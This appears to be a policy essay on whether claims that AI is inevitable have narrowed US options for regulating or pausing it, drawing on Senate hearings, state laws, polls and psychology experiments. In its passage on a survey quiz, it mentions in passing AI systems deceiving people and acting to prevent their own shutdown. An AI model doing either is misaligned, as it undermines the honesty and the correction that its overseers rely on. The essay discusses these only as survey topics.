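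Leach marked passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Three beliefs kept recurring.

The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed the same benefits at the next hearing without that caveat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the US stock market.

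The second was inevitability. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism, the idea that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Someone who holds all three beliefs will see little point in a slowdown, expecting it to postpone cures, fail anyway and help China. Leach also notes that industry witnesses, like accelerationists, contradicted themselves by presenting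 AI as both inevitable and too fragile for anything but light regulation.

The study has serious limits. Leach gives examples of each belief but no counts, so readers cannot tell how often witnesses expressed it or how often anyone disagreed. The paper describes no check by a second reader. It has no comparison group, such as hearings on a technology that nobody called inevitable, and no record of what the senators believed beforehand. Leach argues that industry supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but Senator Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023, four months before Dally did.

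### What the senators went on to propose

The full exchanges show much more support for regulation than Leach's excerpts suggest. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the May 2023 hearing, Booker made his genie remark while asking Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, how Congress should set up an agency to regulate AI. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles", such as machines that improve themselves. Leach also quotes Altman's plea to protect small companies as an appeal to the American dream, but Altman immediately went on to suggest that the government license models above a certain amount of computing power.

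Similarly, Leach treats Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase "American way of putting things in place" as nationalism. The official record of the July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that she was asking for guardrails and did not want the United States simply to defer to other countries' rules.

Senators from both parties liked the idea of licensing. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. The industry was divided. Altman supported licensing, but Christina Montgomery of IBM did not and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

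The subcommittee spent much less time on the proposed six-month pause. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked the witnesses in May whether they supported it. Altman objected that nobody would know what to do when the six months ended, and said developers should have to meet safety standards instead. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for one, said he cared more about stopping companies from releasing AI to 100 million people without outside review.

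Blumenthal then warned that "the world won't wait". Booker said no institution existed to enforce a pause, and added, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the dangers.

Altman's objection was about the pause's merits, and a supporter could have answered it. Booker's came closer to ruling the pause out of consideration. Congress can create enforcement bodies, and the senators had spent much of the hearing discussing an agency that could withdraw a company's licence. Altman had suggested how to identify the models it would cover. Yet neither Booker nor Blumenthal asked whether such an agency could enforce a pause, or whether other countries might agree to one. This exchange is better evidence for Leach's thesis than the genie remarks.

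Blumenthal's better-known comment, that a pause wasn't going to happen, was an aside he made in July while talking about training American workers. He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Two of the three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter, but he moved on to ask which countries were America's closest competitors. He had opened the hearing by calling AI "an inexorable flow of development," and a few minutes later he proposed a licensing regime.

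In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley turned that proposal into a legislative framework. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces its text. Companies developing models as sophisticated as GPT-4 would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections.

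Leach concludes that belief in inevitability persuaded Blumenthal that legislation to slow "or meaningfully shape" AI would not happen. The framework shows that Blumenthal was trying to write a law that would shape AI. But Leach is right about slowing AI. The framework would let a regulator delay one unsafe model by refusing a licence, but not limit the pace of the whole industry. It also does not mention an international agreement to slow down.

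Nvidia's testimony cannot explain this omission, because Dally spoke on 12 September 2023, four days after the senators had announced their plan (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Blumenthal did not become fatalistic either. At the last of the six hearings, in 2024, he told two witnesses that their testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

### Determinism on all sides

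Industry is not alone in talking as though the future were fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifestos, one from each of three camps:

- Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists.
- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

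The study compares texts by Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR on what future each describes, who gains and loses, what role it gives to science, and how much power people have to change course. It finds determinism in all three. Andreessen treats free markets as the only route to prosperity. MIRI expects extinction unless governments build a global "off switch" for AI development. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology, but expects AI to deepen inequality unless they organise against it.

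Calling the MIRI, DAIR and Andreessen texts determinist stretches the word too far. A doctor who says an infection will kill you unless you take antibiotics is not a fatalist. MIRI and DAIR make the same kind of conditional prediction, and both want people to act on it. Only Andreessen's text comes close to claiming inevitability, and Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that even he rejects technological determinism in theory.

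More usefully, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text offers one acceptable remedy and dismisses the others. A lawmaker who trusted only MIRI might ignore wrongful arrests, and one who trusted only DAIR might ignore the risk of losing control of AI. People can therefore narrow a debate without calling anything inevitable. However, three texts cannot represent three whole movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot. They also say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

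Their own remedy is to base policy on AI's observable effects. That would help with biased hiring software, but it could also keep lawmakers from considering a pause, because the disaster a pause is meant to prevent would not be observable until it was too late.

A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach comes closer to testing this. It examined the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The four countries then regulated it very differently. France and Germany came under the European Union's binding AI Act, and China began requiring developers to test public AI services before release. The United States passed no comparable law. Calling AI inevitable evidently does not stop a government from regulating it. But none of the four adopted a pause, so the claim may have kept all four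 from considering one.

### The fight over state laws

The clearest attempt to take options away from American lawmakers was a provision in a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules and that the United States would lose ground to China. Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year version of the ban. She then abandoned the compromise and proposed deleting the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

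Late in 2025, Republican leaders revived the idea of overriding state AI laws but failed to add it to a defence bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes overriding state safety laws as the administration's main way of engaging with AI risk until spring 2026.

Later proposals offered some federal regulation in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws for three years. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this applied to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock called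 the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A Senate draft in September went further on both regulation and preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would have let the government block dangerous models and overridden state AI laws.

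The usual argument for these proposals doesn't depend on inevitability. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Congress has the same dispute about other subjects, such as children's online safety, where the parties disagree over whether federal law should override state law (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

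The patchwork argument has some force, but companies can often handle differences between states by following the strictest rule. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The argument is stronger when states impose incompatible requirements or each require a separate audit.

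The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have directly limited what state lawmakers could do. For ten years, states could not have enforced most AI laws, however good their reasons, and the proposal offered no federal safety rules to replace them. The near-unanimous vote against it is strong evidence that talk of a race with China does not always persuade lawmakers, and states went on to pass their own AI laws.

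| Law | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

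These laws show that inevitability talk has not made regulation impossible. But they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none limits how capable a model may be or how fast developers may improve it. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After months of public argument, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on its merits, arguing that it targeted models for their size and could miss smaller, more dangerous ones.

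### Limits return to Congress

In 2023, OpenAI and senators from both parties supported AI licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how openly OpenAI advocated it and how dramatically the political mood then shifted, to the point that the federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

The mood shifted again after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks for months before the announcement. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slower pace, Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five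 bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

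Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It grew out of a bill she and Obernolte introduced in July, which would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring back licensing by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

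The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican among its three sponsors, goes furthest in controlling the pace of AI development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals is law, and this one is still a discussion draft, not a formal bill. But three years after senators spent only a few minutes dismissing the idea of a pause, members of both parties have sponsored a proposal that would let the government slow the whole industry.

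Lawmakers have therefore discussed most of the main options at some point. The moratorium on state laws and SB 1047 both failed after real debate, while licensing lost support and came back. Even public ownership came up, in a bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 that asked officials to prepare options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. The six-month pause is the option that inevitability claims most likely kept from being considered, because the senators who rejected it never examined how it might work. The 2023 framework also leaves out the more basic choice of whether the United States wants AGI at all and who should decide.

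### Other explanations

Congress might have passed no law to slow AI even if nobody had ever called the technology inevitable, because it rarely passes technology laws of any kind. Senator Chris Coons pointed out at the May 2023 hearing that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though industry was asking for one. Hawley complained in July that senators talked a great deal about regulating large technology companies but never brought meaningful bills to the floor. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists only one AI law enacted by the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent.

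Lobbying is part of the explanation, and it does not require anyone to believe in inevitability. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A company that offers Congress a weak bill is promoting the rules it prefers without claiming that rules are impossible. But money doesn't always decide the result. Large technology companies supported the 2025 moratorium, but it got only one vote in the Senate. The Great American AI Act then met opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

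Party control could explain some of the record. Democrats governed all three states that passed frontier safety laws, and Republicans led the attempts to override them. In 2023 and 2024 each party controlled one house of Congress, which made any major law difficult to pass. The December 2026 proposals followed midterm elections that Democrats won, so the elections, as well as the summer's incidents, may have encouraged the sponsors. But party cannot explain who called AI unstoppable, because Booker and Blumenthal are both Democrats who wanted to regulate it.

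Lack of expertise is harder to separate from Leach's explanation, since lawmakers who don't understand a technology have to rely on witnesses who do. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway. He then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Yet lack of expertise did not lead senators to give up on regulation. Senator Peter Welch repeated the law-lag story, saying it was impossible for Congress to keep up with technology, and concluded that the country needed a new agency.

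Gridlock, money and party explain fairly well why bills fail. They explain less well why the 2023 framework contained no limit on pace, because a framework needs no floor vote and its sponsors were willing to propose measures that much of the industry disliked. Inevitability claims are a more plausible explanation for that omission, since Blumenthal said publicly that a pause would not happen and then left it out. He may also have thought a pause was a bad idea, or unpopular with colleagues whose votes he needed. The interviews that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend could help distinguish these reasons, particularly if researchers asked senators and their staff which drafts they had dropped and why.

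## What the public expects and what it wants

The senators who dismissed a pause in 2023 were predicting what other people would do. Most Americans make a similar prediction about advanced AI, but they tell pollsters they would prefer something else.

### Expecting AI without wanting it

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of what 2,000 American adults expect and want from AI development. The polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted it between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level AI, which is similar to AGI but also pursues complex goals on its own, and of superhuman AI, which is similar to superintelligence.

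| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expect developers to build it | 75% | 67% |
| Expect something to prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Want it never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |
| Want it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The two shares, 75 and 57 per cent, add up to 132 per cent, so at least 32 per cent of adults must both expect expert-level AI and want developers to hold it back. On AI policy more generally, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers had shown that advanced AI was safe.

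The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, had a position to defend: it published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in the same month that it called for a ban on superintelligence. According to the summary, only 5 per cent of Americans support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this figure counts only those who want advanced AI as quickly as possible. About 12 per cent more would leave expert-level AI to normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Under either definition, few people want companies to carry on as they are.

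The figures for particular policies are a less reliable guide to what people want than they appear, because respondents could support several policies at once and some apparently agreed with whatever they were offered. Among those who knew least about AI, for example, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was that group's most popular choice.

The survey also asked people what they expected to happen, not whether anyone could stop AI. Someone who thinks Congress will never act and someone who thinks no law could work would both say they expect AGI. Bryson Gillette nonetheless writes of "the perceived inevitability of development". The survey's descriptions of these systems may also have raised the forecasts by telling respondents that several large companies were already working on them. The description of superhuman AI added that many researchers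 thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

### Knowledge and fatalism

The pollsters in this survey quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. High scorers were likelier than low scorers both to expect expert-level AI (86 per cent against 59) and to want developers to hold it back (71 per cent against 45). They were also likelier to support strong regulation. This counts against the idea that expecting AI makes people give up on limiting it, since many respondents expected the technology and still objected to it.

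The survey doesn't show that knowledge or expectation caused the objections. The quiz included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and most respondents got them wrong. Anyone who got them right already knew something alarming, so the quiz partly measured awareness of danger. High scorers were also older, richer and better educated than low scorers, and any of these differences might explain their views.

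Comparing groups can also hide differences within them. For example, 69 per cent of high scorers who expect expert-level AI might want it held back, compared with 83 per cent of other high scorers. Among low scorers, the figures might be 40 and 52 per cent. These invented numbers are consistent with the real totals of 71 per cent for high scorers and 45 per cent for low scorers. But in both groups, people who expect expert-level AI are less likely to want limits, which is the pattern a fatalist effect would produce.

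The result also depends on how knowledge is measured. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 71 per cent expected expert-level AI, slightly less than in the whole sample, and 46 per cent supported unrestricted development. Many of them may work with AI and profit from it. Even high scorers seem to prefer regulation to a pause. Their three favourite approaches were regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, slow and heavily regulated development, and regulation like that of software. Low scorers' top three included an immediate pause.

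### Too fast, but not to be stopped

Polls not sponsored by campaign groups also find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent chose "too quickly", as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

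Seven months earlier, 63 per cent had given the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are too different to show whether opinion moved over the summer, so we can't tell from them whether the attack on Hugging Face and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown changed anyone's mind. In Pew's poll, 16 per cent of respondents said they weren't sure, while the AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for unsure respondents. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly".

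CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, but they were also hopeful about scientific advances. The Future of Life Institute's own survey found a similar pattern. Only 17 per cent wanted expert-level AI never to be built, and 30 per cent said the same of superhuman AI. Majorities favoured holding advanced AI back only when the count included people who would accept it once it was proved safe.

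Many people also doubt their government will do what they want. In a national survey from early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Of AP-NORC's respondents, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. People with these views could reasonably expect AGI without thinking that the technology itself is unstoppable.

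That kind of distrust may weaken support for limits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found broad support for regulating AI. People who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI or banning some of it, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, so they cannot show what would happen if trust in government rose.

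### Opinion outside the United States

Fewer surveys outside the United States ask directly about pace, but demand for government action exists elsewhere too. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. But as the title suggests, people can want action on AI without treating it as a major political issue, so a politician who ignores them may lose few votes.

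*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a survey about European rules to estimate how people's opinions on AI depend on each other. Among people who found existing rules too lax, 93 per cent supported legal requirements for AI, as did 73 per cent of those who found them too strict. Calling the rules too strict therefore seldom meant opposing all rules for AI, and a poll that asked only whether regulation had gone too far would have missed that.

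GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review covering many countries, also finds general support for regulation and international governance but only low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would carry them out. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that their beliefs about who would win and lose from AI predicted whether they preferred policies that delay job losses or policies that help workers adapt. None of this shows whether people outside the United States think AI is inevitable, and general support for regulation doesn't show how fast people want AI to be developed.

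### Safety against the lead over China

American officials often defend developing AI quickly by warning that China would otherwise win. The public seems to agree in some surveys and disagree in others, depending on what pollsters ask people to give up.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in which 72 per cent rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. It calls this "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. By contrast, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

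*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on surveys by the polling firm Change Research that state the trade-off more openly. The table adds two polls for comparison, from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
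| RAND, spring 2025 | How important US leadership in AI is, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important US leadership in developing AI is | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Axios, May 2025 | Slow development, even if it delays breakthroughs, or fast development, even with mistakes | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Balara for Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
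| Swartz for Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |

RAND and Pew asked about leadership without mentioning any trade-offs, and most people will call a good thing important if they don't have to give anything up for it. The results also depend on the cut-off. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of its scale. If it had counted only scores of 8 or more, the share would have been about 56 per cent. Pew reported 43 per cent, but the share would have been 77 per cent if it had included people who said "somewhat".

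The public seems to consider AI leadership less urgent than some other goals. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 AP-NORC respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

The wording of the Fox News question, by contrast, favors caution. It offers careful development without mentioning that America might lose its lead as a result, and few people would choose to be careless. Change Research's question is fairer because it includes this tradeoff. Its March 2025 survey also found majorities both for keeping America's lead and for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. The RAND and Fox News findings therefore need not contradict each other. Many people want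 both safety and leadership, and most of them choose safety when they can't have both.

Even so, losing the lead could mean anything from weaker exports to a Chinese military able to shut down American power stations, and a voter might accept the first but not the second. Many respondents may also have thought the United States had no lead to lose. In Pew's June survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although most estimates put American models ahead. None of these questions included the option of a slowdown that China would join, which is what advocates of an international agreement propose.

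### Accepting what seems certain

Psychologists have found that people sometimes come to like what they think is bound to happen. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost published the best-known experiments on this in 2002. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people different information about how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People with no party loyalty did not show this shift. In a second experiment, with 203 students, the researchers found a similar pattern for tuition changes large enough for the students to care about.

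Kay and his colleagues called this anticipatory rationalization. People who are stuck with an outcome they dislike can relieve their discomfort by changing how they feel about it. People with no stake in the outcome don't feel that discomfort.

In 2018 Kristin Laurin showed that acceptance can grow further once an expected change takes effect. Laurin compared attitudes just before and just after three events: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case, people rationalized the new situation more in the days after it began than in the days before, although they had known for some time it was coming.

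If this theory applies to AI, persuading people that AGI is certain would make them like it more. Most Americans expect advanced AI and don't want it yet, which seems to contradict the theory. But the theory is about how opinions change, and a single survey cannot show what people would think if they thought AGI was less certain. Perhaps 64 per cent want superhuman AI held back now, and 75 per cent would if they thought governments could hold it back.

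Laurin's work also suggests that some of today's opposition could fade once advanced AI is in use. There is little sign of this so far. In the Fox News poll, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in six months, and 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. But this is only a loose test, because AI has no single starting date, as a smoking ban or an inauguration does.

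Telling people that something is certain can also backfire. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons found that people rationalized a restriction on their freedom when it was definitely coming, but resented it when it still might not happen. Psychologists call this resentment reactance. Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives* (2026) interprets local fights against data centres as reactance, and argues that other people have absorbed the idea of an AI future so completely that they no longer feel it as a threat to their freedom. The site does not test this interpretation, which suggests that the same claim could make some people give up and others organise.

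### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have varied how inevitable AI seems and then measured support for limiting it. Several have varied something related.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (summarised in UC Merced 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth was given no date. According to UC Merced, people told that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. ScienceBlog reports that support for policy responses hardly changed either.

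All three dates came with the message that AI was coming, so the experiment cannot show how people respond when they hear that somebody could stop it. It could also have missed modest effects. With about 610 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a difference on a yes-or-no question only if it was around 8 percentage points or more.

Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett studied how people in the United States, Britain and Australia respond when AI development is framed as a race. Their summary in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme, describes two experiments with 762 people in total. Participants who read about the threat of AI development by another group felt more threatened but were no more likely to say they supported deregulation. In a further study with 595 people, however, similar appeals made participants more willing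 to accept a government's decision to revoke existing rules and changed how they judged the leaders responsible.

If that result holds up, ordinary polls could miss the main effect of such rhetoric. A voter could tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then not mind when a government repeals them. But the programme gives no effect sizes, and its conclusion that threatening rhetoric "undermines AI regulation" goes too far, because the researchers measured attitudes, not laws.

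Feeling powerless doesn't always lead to resignation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI in politics. Those participants reported less control over their own lives and became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even without this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a stop. But learning about a harm could by itself explain the increase in support. Feeling little personal control is also different from thinking that no government could act.

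Other experiments confirm that short messages can change opinions about regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and bad news raised it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who considered AI's effects unpredictable preferred safety more strongly when they chose between sets of rules. The researchers measured that belief beforehand and did not change it, so it may not have caused the stronger preference.

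The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has come closest to testing a way to reduce fatalism about AI. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers explained to participants in focus groups and interviews that AI is a computer process without human awareness. Participants then stopped describing AI as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as a technology people can control. The institute's later guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises them to distinguish AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear".

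The evidence for that change is thin. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 36 participants in the focus groups and 50 in each of the two rounds of interviews. The institute also ran randomised experiments with 7,867 adults, but those mostly tested messages about bias. Another drawback is that the explanation reassured people partly by persuading them that AI could not take over, which many researchers dispute. People who feel in control because they no longer see a danger may have less reason to support a pause.

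### The missing experiment

A proper test would randomly divide people into three groups. The first would read that nobody can stop AGI, the second would read that governments could stop it if they chose to, and the third, a control group, would read neutral facts about AI. All three texts would describe the same arrival date, benefits and dangers, so that only the claim about stopping it differed.

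Ideally the texts would also come from the same speaker, since people may trust a chief executive more or less than a campaigner. Dario Amodei could supply both, because he changed his mind between January and September 2026 about slowing AI. The researchers would have to remove his warnings about swarms of AI agents from the later text, or they would also be testing the effect of fear.

After reading, participants would say how likely AGI is and, separately, whether governments could prevent it. Bryson Gillette's survey asked only for the forecast. If the texts changed the forecast but not the belief about prevention, the experiment would have failed to vary inevitability in the sense that matters. The researchers would then ask whether people want AGI, whether they think limits would work, and whether they support particular limits, such as a pause or a treaty. These answers would help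 to separate three ways in which people might respond to an inevitability claim:

| Response to hearing that nobody can stop AGI | Wants AGI | Thinks limits would work | Supports limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | More | Less | Less |
| Resignation | No change | Less | Less |
| Reactance | Less | Less, or no change | More |

Resignation is the effect most relevant to the charge that inevitability claims close off options, because resigned people would give up on a policy they still want. To detect the subtler effect that Veitch and his colleagues found, the researchers should also ask participants how they would react if a government repealed an existing safety law. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so the researchers could also offer participants a chance to write to their representative. They could repeat the questions a few weeks later to see whether any effect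 lasted.

Suppose 64 per cent of the control group support a pause and the inevitability text lowers that to 59 per cent. The experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 4,500 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. That total is less than twice the size of Menon and Zhang's study. Testing whether lawmakers respond in the same way would be harder because Congress has only 535 voting members, though researchers could recruit some of the thousands of staff who advise members.
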